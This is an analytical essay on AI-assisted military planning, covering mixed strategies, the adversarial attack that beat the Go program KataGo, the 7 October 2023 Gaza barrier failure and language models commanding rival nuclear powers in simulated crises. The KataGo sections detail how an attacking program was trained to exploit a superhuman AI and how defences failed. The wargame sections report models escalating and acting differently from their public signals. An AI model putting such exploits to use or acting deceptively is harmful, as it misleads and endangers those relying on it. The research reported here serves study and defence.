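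Suppose software predicts that one route gives an 80% chance of destroying a target, with an expected loss of two aircraft, and another gives a 60% chance with no losses. If destroying the target is worth *V* aircraft, the first route is worth 0.8*V* − 2 and the second 0.6*V*, so the first is better only if *V* is more than 10. Better software can refine the two probabilities, but someone still has to decide whether the target is worth more than 10 aircraft. A staff that gets hundreds of such predictions a day has to make that kind of decision much more often.

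Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude, in an abstract reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), that armed forces adopting AI will tend to become more complex and that their opponents will try to attack their data and judgement. An enemy might attack the data with decoys and the judgement by creating situations in which a commander's priorities conflict.

DASH-3 supports the argument about data, since the best program depended on one company's careful preparation. It is weaker evidence about judgement, because the organisers gave participants the commander's intent in advance. The programs in DASH-2 could rank options by that intent, so software can apply a judgement once a person has stated it clearly. The hard cases are those that the commander did not foresee. Even if judgement becomes more valuable, it may not become more common, particularly if headquarters cut the planning jobs in which officers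 acquire it.

Defenders of automation reply that good judgement is of little use if it comes too late. ClearanceJobs' *The Air Force's Fastest Combat Weapon Isn't a Jet, It's AI* (2026) argues that failure to adapt, like poor planning, has lost many battles. The standard US process for planning a day's air missions takes 72 hours, and CSET's *Beyond Targeting* suggests that decision support could shorten it. An enemy missile launcher that moves every 12 hours will move six times in those 72 hours. A rougher plan based on a more recent position would have a better chance of hitting it.

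Speed can also make up for a lack of surprise. An enemy who expects a bomber from the north still needs time to move air defences there, so an obvious plan may work if carried out within the hour but fail the next day. This advantage shrinks if the enemy uses software to respond as quickly, or has already worked out what the attacker's software will recommend. Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) makes a strong case for acting before the enemy does, but lists "eluding predictable results" among the problems that earlier research left unsolved.

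DASH's time savings matter more for some kinds of planning than for others. Cutting 19 minutes to one is a large gain for a crew whose aircraft are low on fuel and whose home airfield has just been bombed. But the 18 minutes saved are less than 0.5% of a 72-hour planning process. A headquarters with three days to plan has time to spend those minutes, and many more, questioning the software's first answer.

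## A superhuman Go program beaten by a weak opponent

The Air Force did not score machine-written plans against an enemy who had studied earlier plans. Researchers have tested a strong program against such an opponent in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) built an attacking program that lost to amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which plays far better than any human.

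KataGo lost because it misjudged certain positions. But a program that judges everything correctly can still be exploited if it always makes the same choice, as a small game with two targets shows.

### Striking North or South

Suppose an attacker can strike one of two targets, North or South, and a defender can guard only one of them. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The attacker's gains are:

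| | Defender guards North | Defender guards South |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes North | 0 | 4 |
| Attacker strikes South | 2 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the attacker strikes North. If the defender guards North, only strikes on South succeed, and the attacker gains 2 × (1 − *p*) on average. If the defender guards South, the attacker gains 4 × *p* on average. A defender who knows *p* will guard whichever target leaves the attacker with less, so the attacker can count only on the smaller of the two amounts. That smaller amount is largest when the two are equal. Setting 2 × (1 − *p*) = 4 × *p* gives *p* = 1/3. The attacker's best mixed strategy is therefore to strike North at random with probability 1/3, which guarantees an average gain of 4/3.

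The attacker does best to strike the more valuable target less often because the defender has more to lose there and so guards it more. By the same method, the defender does best to guard North two times in three, which holds the attacker to 4/3 whatever the attacker does. Game theorists call 4/3 the value of the game, because the attacker can guarantee that much and the defender can prevent anything more.

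A planning tool that always picks North earns 0 against a defender who knows this, so its exploitability, the shortfall from the value of the game, is the full 4/3. If the tool picks North 60% of the time, a defender who knows the percentage will guard North every time. The attacker will then gain 2 in only 40% of strikes, an average of 0.8, so the tool's exploitability is about 0.53. Some randomness is better than none, but the attacker gets the full 4/3 only with the right proportions of North and South.

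Defenders can be exploitable too. If a defender's software always guards North because a loss there would be worse, it always leaves South open. An attacker who has noticed this will strike South and gain 2, which is 50% more than the average of 4/3 to which the defender could have limited the loss.

The best mixed strategy has an exploitability of zero even if the enemy has a copy of the software and knows the one-in-three rule, as long as the attacker hides the result of each day's draw.

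### Predictable to its owner, to an enemy, or to similar software

Officers who call software predictable often mean that they can foresee what it will recommend. This is usually desirable, because someone who knows what routes the software normally produces will notice an odd one. Whether an enemy can foresee the recommendation too is a separate question, which depends on whether the enemy has a copy of the system or has watched it for long enough. Even without either, an enemy might predict the system's choices by running similar software, for example if both sides use language models trained on much the same text.

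An enemy can exploit a system that its own owners cannot predict. Suppose a program chooses between North and South by a complicated calculation from the day's weather data. Its owners cannot guess the answer, and over a year it picks North on a third of days, as the theory recommends. An enemy with the program and the same data can run the calculation each morning and guard the right target every time, so the attacker gains nothing. A staff could instead roll a die and strike North on a one or a two. The staff would understand this method perfectly, and an enemy who had read it still could not hold the attacker's average gain below 4/3.

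When both sides use similar software, either side can benefit by exploiting the similarity. If both programs favour the more valuable target, the attacker strikes North, the defender guards North, and the attack fails. An attacker who foresees this by running its own software will strike South and gain 2, but a defender who foresees that will guard South. Neither side can solve this problem by thinking one step further, but a mixed strategy avoids the need to outguess the opponent.

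### How the attack on KataGo worked

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. They try to surround territory and capture enemy stones by enclosing them completely. The Go program KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and KataGo then searches ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

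Unlike the attacker and defender in the game with two targets, Go players take turns and hide nothing. A perfect Go program could therefore play the same way every time without becoming exploitable. But Go has more than 10^170 possible positions, so nobody can compute perfect play. KataGo was bound to have weaknesses, although they might have been too hard for anyone to find.

To look for weaknesses in KataGo, the researchers trained a second program against a copy of it that did not learn from its defeats. The attacking program learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacking program started from random play and would have lost every game to the strongest version of KataGo, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions. Whenever it won often enough,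 they moved it on to a later version or let KataGo search more deeply.

Training the first attacker took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by leading KataGo to pass when passing would end the game with the attacker ahead. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. But repeating the training against the patched program produced a new attacker that used a different method.

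This attacker leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Training the attacker took about 14% of KataGo's computing budget. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move. Deeper search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

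KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning gave almost no warning. It typically stayed above 99% for most of a game that KataGo went on to lose, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. Anyone who relied on it would have felt safe while the opponent was setting up the capture. A commander who sees a plan with a 99% chance of success can be misled in the same way if the enemy has prepared for exactly that plan.

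An amateur can beat the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. No one could have predicted these results by ranking the three by overall strength. For the same reason, a planning tool that outscores human staffs in every exercise may still lose to an opponent who has trained only to beat it.

### Other programs and human attackers

The attacking program did poorly against Go programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. This was partly because it predicted these opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, so its predictions were often wrong.

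People were much better than the attacker at using its method against new opponents. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat Leela Zero, and other people repeated the attack on several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

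An enemy may therefore not need a copy of the exact system, because someone who understands why one program fails can look for the same failure in similar programs. This was possible in Go because the programs had similar designs and training, and because the weakness was simple enough for a person to learn.

### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began repairing the weakness by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, using about half as much computing as before, and it won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits. The attacker still won by capturing a ring, but in a slightly different way.

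Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In the first, which came from KataGo's developer, the program practised from hand-picked positions. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker found a way to beat KataGo and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network at the time combined information from small neighbourhoods step by step, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings.

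The table gives results at 65,536 visits per move, a very deep search. The figure for the December 2023 network comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website.

| Defence | Games won by an attacker trained against it |
|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

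The two networks faced different attackers, so the rise from 27% to 56% does not show that KataGo got worse. The results also do not show that the defences were useless. One attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, points out that attackers also had to work harder than they would have against an undefended KataGo. But training the attacker that won 81% of games took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program.

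Another new attacker, which did not use a ring, led the December 2023 network to give away two stones needlessly in a position where the rules against repetition then stopped the network from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, but did worse against deeper search.

Defending against a known attack was much easier. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. However, the networks did not learn a general defence, and small changes to the stones inside the ring defeated them again. A human would find each version about equally easy to handle, and Tseng and colleagues say that even novices can easily learn the defence.

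The transformer's failure suggests that the older type of network did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play did. A program that trains only against itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges, because neither side plays towards them. If so, a military that tests its planning software against itself could miss weaknesses that a different opponent would find.

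A mixed design gave better results, but on an easier test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformer layers with the older kind. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this reduced the attacker's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. The test was easier because it used the original attacker, without retraining it against the new network. KataGo's practice positions had also stopped the original attacker, but not a retrained version.

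### Where the defences stand in 2026

KataGo's developers were still repairing its blind spots through 2025, according to the project's *Extra Networks* (2025). The same page says that neural networks in Go are already weak at handling very large groups and races to capture. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists KataGo's exploitability among the flaws of programs of this type.

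KataGo's website announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and volunteers were still generating practice games that summer. A transformer-based design followed, according to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. Both announcements concern playing strength and give no results against a retrained attacker. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to the current ones. The new design alone is not much reassurance, because their own transformer was also vulnerable, although they said a much deeper one might do better.

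### How far war resembles Go

The attack on KataGo depended on favourable conditions. The attacker could check which move KataGo would make in any position, KataGo did not change during the attack, both sides saw the whole board, and losing a game did the attacker no harm. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a copy of a commercial or open-source program has the first two advantages. They did not study military software, so any comparison with it is an inference.

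Commercial language models, such as those on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, meet some of these conditions. An opponent can put thousands of military problems to the public versions. This might reveal a general preference, such as for attacking from the flank. It would not reveal the plan for a particular day, which also depends on secret intelligence, the headquarters' instructions and any extra training the military has given the model. The supplier may notice the questions or change the model.

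A leaked military system is much closer to the Go case. An opponent could run the system in private any number of times, and it would stay the same until its owner learned of the leak. The opponent would still have to guess what information the real system was receiving.

An enemy that has only watched a system, as Hamas could watch the automated barrier around Gaza, has fewer chances to learn, because it sees how the system behaves only in situations that have come up. If officers can reject the system's recommendations, the enemy also cannot tell which actions came from the software. The enemy can run small tests, such as flying a drone towards a radar and timing the response, but each test uses resources and may alert the defender. The Go expert also learned by watching, but he studied games in which an attacker had already found the way to win.

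In all of these cases, the enemy can practice only under imperfect conditions. The rules of Go are exact, so a method that works in practice games works in real ones. A simulated war omits or misrepresents much that matters, so a plan that beats a leaked program in simulation may fail in the field. A failed attack can also lead to deaths and reveal the method.

Hidden information makes software harder to exploit in war than in Go in some ways and easier in others. The program that beat KataGo could only place stones or pass, and every stone was visible to KataGo. An enemy in war may not know where the other side's forces are, but it can use decoys and false signals to create situations the software handles badly.

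Human review might also stop an attack of this kind. Even a far weaker player who was watching KataGo and knew to look for rings could have stepped in, but would have had to overrule a program reporting a 99% chance of victory.

The Go analogy therefore applies best to a leaked system with a narrow, repetitive job, such as assigning interceptors to incoming missiles, because an opponent could simulate thousands of engagements fairly well. It applies least to a campaign plan that a staff writes once. The Go results can't be used to estimate how often military software would lose, but they are good evidence that a system with a high average score can still lose to an opponent who can practise against it.

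### The cost of choosing at random

A mixed strategy gives up gains against an enemy who is not paying attention. If the defender in the game with two targets guards each one half the time, always striking North gains 2 on average, compared with 4/3 for the best mixed strategy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), a paper on game-playing programs, also notes that an unexploitable strategy gives up what a player could have won by targeting a weak opponent's habits. But *StratFormer* (2026) warns that a strategy designed to beat one particular opponent can itself be highly exploitable if the player has misjudged that opponent.

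The better choice depends on how likely the enemy is to know the strategy. Let *r* be the probability that the defender guards each target half the time, and suppose that otherwise the defender knows the attacker's strategy. Always striking North then earns 2 × *r* on average, while the mixed strategy earns 4/3 either way, so always striking North is better only if *r* is more than 2/3. By the same reasoning, given the bomber's chances of success in the Air Force example, a commander should toss a coin to choose the route unless more than 80% sure that the enemy does not expect the bomber to always take the northern one.

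Officers would also have to accept the result of the die roll. In the game with two targets, the roll should come up South two times in three, although North is worth twice as much. If officers overruled half of the South rolls because South looked wrong, the force would strike North two times in three, and its guaranteed gain would fall from 4/3 to 2/3. A commander may reasonably find it hard to tell a crew that they are taking the more dangerous route because of a die roll.

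Choosing at random among a program's options doesn't correct an error that affects all of them. If a program overlooks cloud and sends infrared weapons in all ten of its plans, whichever plan is picked will have the same flaw. KataGo had this kind of problem because it misjudged the ring whichever of its preferred moves it played.

Researchers can calculate the right proportions only for small games. *StratFormer* did so for a test game with 936 distinct situations a player could face. Other methods have beaten professionals at poker and handled Stratego, a much larger board game in which players hide their pieces. These games resemble war more closely than Go does, but they have fixed rules and agreed scores. A headquarters would have to estimate the payoffs itself, and errors in those estimates would produce the wrong proportions.

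### The cost of updating and of secrecy

Updating a system can force an enemy to redo some of its work. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended programs, none of them for Go, against 432 versions of an attacking method. The most damaging versions were mostly different from one program to another, so an attacker would have to adjust the method for each defence.

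But the enemy may not need long. Training the ring attacker took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on a single processor of a now-old type. Spread evenly over 100 such processors, the training would take about 22 days, and the later retraining about 12. If a leaked system were as easy to simulate as Go, yearly updates would leave the enemy many months to use what it had found. Each update also takes the owner time to test, and officers have to relearn where the software tends to fail.

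Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that updates the program while an attacker is still learning to beat it. This could work for a system that the owner runs centrally, because the owner might notice repeated probing, but it would not work against an attacker practising on a stolen copy. The owner also has to recognise the attack, and in war there may be no clear sign of one until a battle has been lost.

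Secrecy makes a system harder to practise against, but it also keeps out people who might find its faults. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before they did. Outside researchers found them because the program was open, and the developer could then start repairing them. A military can hire its own attackers if it gives them the real system, enough computing power, and permission to report embarrassing results.

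Secrecy is also less useful for a system that resembles public ones, as FineArt's losses show. It has to last as long as the system is in service, whereas a force that relies on a good mixed strategy has to hide each random choice only until it attacks. Maven has more than 100,000 users, any of whom could describe what it tends to recommend.

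## The automated Gaza border barrier on 7 October 2023

Hamas watched Israel's border defences from inside Gaza and practised attacking replicas of some of them. On 7 October 2023 its fighters disabled much of the barrier, broke through in more than 100 places, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took more than 200 hostages. The Israeli military had kept fewer soldiers at the border because it trusted the barrier. It had also decided that Hamas did not want a large war, and this belief explains more of the surprise than the technology does.

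Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that, three years after the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry into it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the military's investigations of itself. Israel National News reports that experts led by retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of these investigations in 2025 and judged a few unsatisfactory.

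### Automatic sensors and remote-controlled guns

Israel finished the barrier in December 2021. According to Ynet's *Israel announces completion of underground Gaza border barrier*, it was 65 kilometres long and had a fence more than six metres high, hundreds of cameras, radars and other sensors, and an underground wall with its own sensors to detect tunnelling. The defence ministry kept the wall's depth secret.

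Towers along the fence carried cameras and machine guns linked to radar and heat sensors. In *How Hamas broke through Israel's border defenses during Oct. 7 attack*, a Washington Post investigation, Rubin and Morris write that the towers "relied partly on automation, partly on remote control", but they do not specify which functions were automated. Other descriptions suggest that the sensors detected movement automatically, while soldiers in nearby bases watched and interpreted the camera images and called for troops. The defence ministry described the weapons as remote-controlled, so a soldier presumably chose each target and fired.

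The barrier was thus less automated than a Patriot battery in automatic mode, which fires unless someone stops it. But soldiers operated its cameras and guns remotely. A soldier in a watchtower can still look out and shoot if the radio fails, whereas one who operates the tower's gun from a base can do neither once the link is down.

Much of the equipment also depended on the same few sites, so damage to one headquarters could disable undamaged sensors elsewhere. Alon Eviatar, a reserve officer who once served in Israel's signals intelligence unit, told Rubin and Morris that the attackers destroyed the communications at the regional command centre near Kibbutz Re'im, and "even the systems that activated the sensors on the fence itself".

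### What Hamas learned by watching

In 2016, Hamas began planning how to defeat the Gaza Division, the Israeli force on the border, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) collects reports from Israeli observers that Hamas members flew drones along the fence every day, practised attacking replicas of observation posts and knew where the cameras were. In the summer of 2023, Hamas also let protests at the fence become unusually violent, and junior Israeli intelligence officers thought it was testing how Israel would respond.

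Israeli intelligence even knew how Hamas planned to use what it learned. In May 2022 it obtained a detailed version of a 40-page attack plan, which it code-named Jericho Wall. Under the plan, drones would knock out cameras and communications before fighters attacked bases and communities on a sabbath or religious holiday. 7 October 2023 was both a sabbath and a religious holiday. Hanauer and Connell write that it is unclear whether the military had ever assessed how vulnerable the sensors were, or had a plan for operating without them.

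Hamas had to know where the barrier's equipment stood and what depended on it, and an attacker can learn the same things about a line of concrete forts. It did not have to predict an algorithm's choices, as it would to exploit a planning program. The case is therefore weak evidence that machines' decisions are easier to anticipate than people's. One of the most predictable responses that morning was human. Soldiers take cover from rockets, so officers stayed below their lookouts when the sirens sounded.

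The underground wall may have been effective enough to change how Hamas attacked. Ynet's *What we've learned* reports that Raad Saad, a senior Hamas commander, designed an invasion above ground because Israel had blocked the tunnels. But it dates the original plan to 2017, while the ministry's figure of three and a half years' construction implies that building began in 2018. The wall may therefore have influenced later versions of the plan more than the first.

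DW reports that after a war with Hamas in May 2021, the Israeli military concluded that the underground barrier had reduced infiltration to a minimum. This conclusion was reasonable for tunnels, but it was poor evidence of safety above ground, because an enemy who stops using one route may be preparing another.

### What commanders knew, hour by hour

The attack began at 6:29 a.m. with a barrage of rockets. Snipers shot at the cameras, and drones carrying explosives struck watchtowers and communications towers. In the first assault, 1,175 attackers faced 671 soldiers, according to Ynet, and about 5,500 attackers took part over the day. Rubin and Morris, writing that October, counted about 30 breaches in the barrier, but the military later counted 114.

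Losing the sensors did not prevent the alarm. Brigadier General Avi Rosenfeld, who commanded the Gaza Division, announced multiple break-ins at 6:37. But his superiors did not know how large the attack was. The Jerusalem Post gives the share of the 114 breaches that senior commanders knew about as the morning went on:

| Time | Share known | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 7:30 a.m. | 40% | 46 |
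| 10:00 a.m. | 60% | 68 |
| 11:30 a.m. | 85% | 97 |

By about noon, most of the attackers had gone back to Gaza with their hostages.

The 46 breaches that commanders knew of at 7:30 should have been enough to show that the defence plan had failed. The military's worst case before the war was an incursion by about 70 attackers in two places, according to Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, or in four to eight places, according to Ynet. Even compared with the highest of these figures, commanders knew of more than five times as many breaches as the plan allowed for.

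Yet they kept relying on Rosenfeld for updates, although Hamas had overrun his headquarters and he had little idea what was happening. He did not ask the air force for help until 9:47, and his superiors did not realise until about noon that his division had collapsed. The damage to cameras and communications helps explain why they missed the other breaches, but not why they didn't change their minds after learning of 46.

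Reporting by people also broke down during the attack. Hamas killed or wounded so many officers in the southern part of the sector that a replacement commander took hours to gain control there. Troops did not reach Nir Oz, one of the worst-hit communities, until the attackers had left. A headquarters that sends help in response to reports will tend to neglect places it gets no reports from, whether it relies on sensors or on officers with radios.

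Separate communications helped soldiers defend a training base in Zikim. They belonged to a different command centre, and their radios and phones still worked. The duty officer reached the brigade's commander, who drove to the base, and his troops held it, though seven died defending it. Also at Zikim, however, soldiers retreated from a smaller group of attackers who had landed by sea, and that group went on to kill 17 people.

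### Fewer soldiers, trained for a smaller attack

According to Zitun, the military's investigators found that confidence in the barrier had led to fewer troops along the border. Amir Tibon, a journalist who moved to the border community of Nahal Oz in 2014, remembered that every community had combat units at that time. After Israel built the underground wall, he said, "it was decided that the forces weren't needed anymore". He thought that 20 soldiers in each community would have changed the day completely.

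Hamas attacked more than 20 communities, so Tibon's proposal would have added at least 400 soldiers to the 671. The total would have nearly matched the number of attackers in the first assault, but attackers over the whole day would still have outnumbered the defenders by about five to one. Hamas would also have seen the extra soldiers and might have planned for them. Still, the soldiers would have been close to the people who needed protection and would not have had to fight to reach them along roads that Hamas controlled.

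The barrier was only one reason for the withdrawals. The military moved units to the West Bank to protect settlements and fight new militant groups there. Three months before the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the military to concentrate on Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and the West Bank. Confidence in the fence and a belief that Hamas wanted quiet would each have been a reason to send troops elsewhere, and the published findings do not show how much each contributed to the reductions.

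The troops who remained had trained to rely on cameras and sensors to warn them of intruders, according to Rubin and Morris. An inquiry into the Paga outpost, where 18 soldiers died, found that troops there had not trained adequately for a large raid, according to Ynet's *IDF probe*. They are unlikely to have practised fighting one with their surveillance equipment out of action, which Hamas forced them to do.

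JNS's *IDF probe* reports that the investigators traced this gap to repeated disturbances at the fence, not to technology. The disturbances had taken up the company's time and influenced its drills. The air force also had no plan for repelling a mass ground invasion, and the army had never drilled for attackers seizing road junctions, where many reinforcements died. The expectation of a small attack explains these omissions, whatever the defenders thought of their sensors.

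### The belief that Hamas did not want war

Israel's leaders thought Hamas cared more about governing Gaza, and about the income from Qatari aid and Gazans' jobs in Israel, than about fighting. In its own summary, the military calls this a "grave mistake" that Hamas had encouraged through deception, according to Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Officers who knew about Jericho Wall mostly regarded it as something Hamas hoped to be able to do one day. Herzi Halevi, who became head of the military in January 2023, learned of it only after the attack.

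Junior staff disagreed. The observers on the border, most of them young women, reported that men with maps were examining the fence and that drills were becoming more frequent. Superiors told one observer that the men were farmers, and a commander threatened another with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense", according to Hanauer and Connell. A signals intelligence sergeant known publicly as V warned that Hamas was training to carry out the Jericho Wall plan, but a lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded "imaginary".

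The observers had seen many of these preparations through the barrier's cameras and sensors. Senior officers rejected the conclusions people had drawn from this evidence of the coming attack, and in this respect they relied on the barrier too little.

Hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that dozens of Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. Halevi and other senior officials discussed this and decided it was probably an exercise, as it had been several times before. Their reasoning looks worse in hindsight, and judging them fairly would require knowing how many similar warnings had come to nothing. But they had Hamas's plan, and no one had told analysts to look for signs that Hamas was carrying it out.

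The military has changed its account of the warnings. Investigators reported in February 2025 that nobody had detected any sign of the attack, even at the lowest level of intelligence. In November, Turgeman's committee found that the military had held high-quality intelligence and that the observers had spotted enemy activity well before the war. The later finding is more credible because it fits junior staff's written warnings. In October 2026 the new head of the military honoured V, as JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026) reports.

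Reliance on a system is easier to test than reliance on an assumption about an enemy. The military could have switched off the cameras along a stretch of the barrier during an exercise and timed how long its troops took to find a group of intruders, but no exercise could have shown whether Hamas wanted war. More sensors would not have settled that question either, because an officer who believed that Hamas was only posing could interpret each new observation as more posing. A better safeguard would have been to write down in advance what evidence would prove the belief wrong.

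### How much of the failure to attribute to technology

The best argument for blaming technology is that several official findings do so. Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, concluded that Israel had overestimated the barrier's strength, according to Michigan Public (2025). The military found that it had relied too heavily "on intelligence, barriers, and defensive measures alone", Dawn (2025) reports. But Turgeman's committee did not list the barrier or its equipment among its six main causes, which include the misjudgement of Hamas, the lack of warning and the neglect of Jericho Wall.

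The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas* presents a broader charge, that Israeli intelligence trusted technology at the expense of people. Israel did have few informants in Gaza, but it had also cut back its technical surveillance. According to Hanauer and Connell, the signals intelligence unit had stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies and had paused its coverage of Gaza at night and on weekends, and the attack came early on a Saturday. Israel was paying less attention to Gaza through both informants and technology, as one would expect if it thought Hamas was not a serious threat.

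It is impossible to give technology a percentage of the blame, because the planners' mistakes about Hamas and about the barrier multiplied each other. To use invented numbers, suppose that they put the chance of a mass attack in any year at 1%, and the chance that it would get through the barrier at 10%. They would expect a disaster once in 1,000 years, and removing troops would seem safe. If the true chances were 20% and 90%, the real risk was 18% a year. Correcting only the belief about Hamas would have raised the planners' estimate from 0.1% to 2%, and correcting only the belief about the barrier would have raised it to 0.9%. Either correction alone might have kept more soldiers at the border.

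If Israel had trusted the barrier less, it would probably still have been surprised, because Hanauer and Connell estimate that even working sensors would have given only a few minutes' warning. But it might have kept more troops near the border and given them communications that did not depend on the same vulnerable sites. Over-reliance on the barrier therefore did more to raise the number of deaths than to cause the surprise.

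A conventional defence can also be surprised. In 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel, whose intelligence staff had explained away ample evidence of an attack because they were convinced that Egypt would not fight without a stronger air force. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists six findings from the Israeli military's investigation of the 2023 attack, three of which also appeared in the official inquiry into the 1973 war. Over-reliance on surveillance technology was not one of those three. With more soldiers and fewer cameras on the border, Israel might even have had less warning in 2023, because its observers would have seen fewer of Hamas's drills.

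More soldiers could still have limited the damage. Investigators credited an early decision to send a tank to the fence with reducing the harm at Kibbutz Sufa. Being awake and ready was not enough alone. The troops at Paga had carried out their dawn readiness drill that morning, but they were short of ammunition and equipment and had trained for a different kind of fight, and they lost the outpost.

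The Jerusalem Post reported that the military's investigators recommended a security zone beyond the border, full plans for a complete surprise, and forces better prepared to fight invaders. It also reported that by October 2026 the military was calling for a larger army and building its strategy around the risk of surprise attack. These measures would help whether the next failure came from a sensor or from a mistaken belief about the enemy, but a larger army is expensive, and years of quiet would again make it tempting to send the soldiers elsewhere.

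## Language models commanding both sides in simulated crises

An enemy facing machine-written plans would have to predict the machine's decisions, which Hamas did not have to do to defeat the barrier around Gaza. Similar software might make the enemy's predictions easier. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) came close to testing this by having three language models command rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises and forecast each other's moves. The models had habits that an opponent could learn, but one behaved so differently under a deadline that opponents who counted on its earlier restraint lost.

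### The wargames of 2024

Two years earlier, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had already put language models in command of simulated countries. According to a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, each simulation had eight nations, all run by the same model, which was one of five tested, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all the models escalated early on, although peaceful actions outnumbered aggressive ones, and that some of the escalation was sudden and hard to predict. That is how the results looked to researchers, and it does not establish whether one copy of a model could have predicted what another would do.

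Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and could not model meaningful differences in opponents' characteristics. The experiment also varied the backgrounds of the simulated players. If a model gives much the same advice whoever is in command, an enemy can forecast the advice without studying the commander. Sensitivity to framing makes the advice harder to forecast, because the enemy would need to know how the headquarters had worded its question.

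### How Payne's tournament worked

Payne, who studies war at King's College London, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The games lasted 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next action. It then chose a public signal, which stated what it intended to do, and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Neither side saw the other's signal or action until both had chosen. The models also received a record of the opponent's last five turns and of any earlier move that had gone far beyond its signal.

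Payne scored the 30 possible actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. After each turn, the side that had acted more forcefully gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps and told only the side that had taken it.

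### The effect of deadlines

Some scenarios set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win. The others had only a general limit of 40 turns. The table excludes games that models played against copies of themselves.

| | Without a deadline | With a deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses (100%) | 2 wins, 4 losses (33%) | 8 wins, 4 losses (67%) |
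| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses (0%) | 6 wins, 2 losses (75%) | 6 wins, 6 losses (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses (25%) | 3 wins, 5 losses (38%) | 4 wins, 8 losses (33%) |

Claude's fall and GPT-5.2's rise largely reflect the same games, the ones they played against each other. Claude won all three of these without a deadline and lost all three with one, while against Gemini it slipped only from 3–0 to 2–1. If deadlines made no difference, each of the two models' results would still split this unevenly by chance about 6% of the time. The reversal suggests that deadlines matter, but 21 games are too few to establish this, as Payne acknowledges.

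The effect of the deadlines is also hard to separate from the effect of the stories that came with them. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that success required decisive nuclear action, and in another that they must consider all options because their country faced destruction. The best evidence for an effect of the deadline itself comes from a contest over mineral deposits, whose briefing did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 won both of its games in that scenario.

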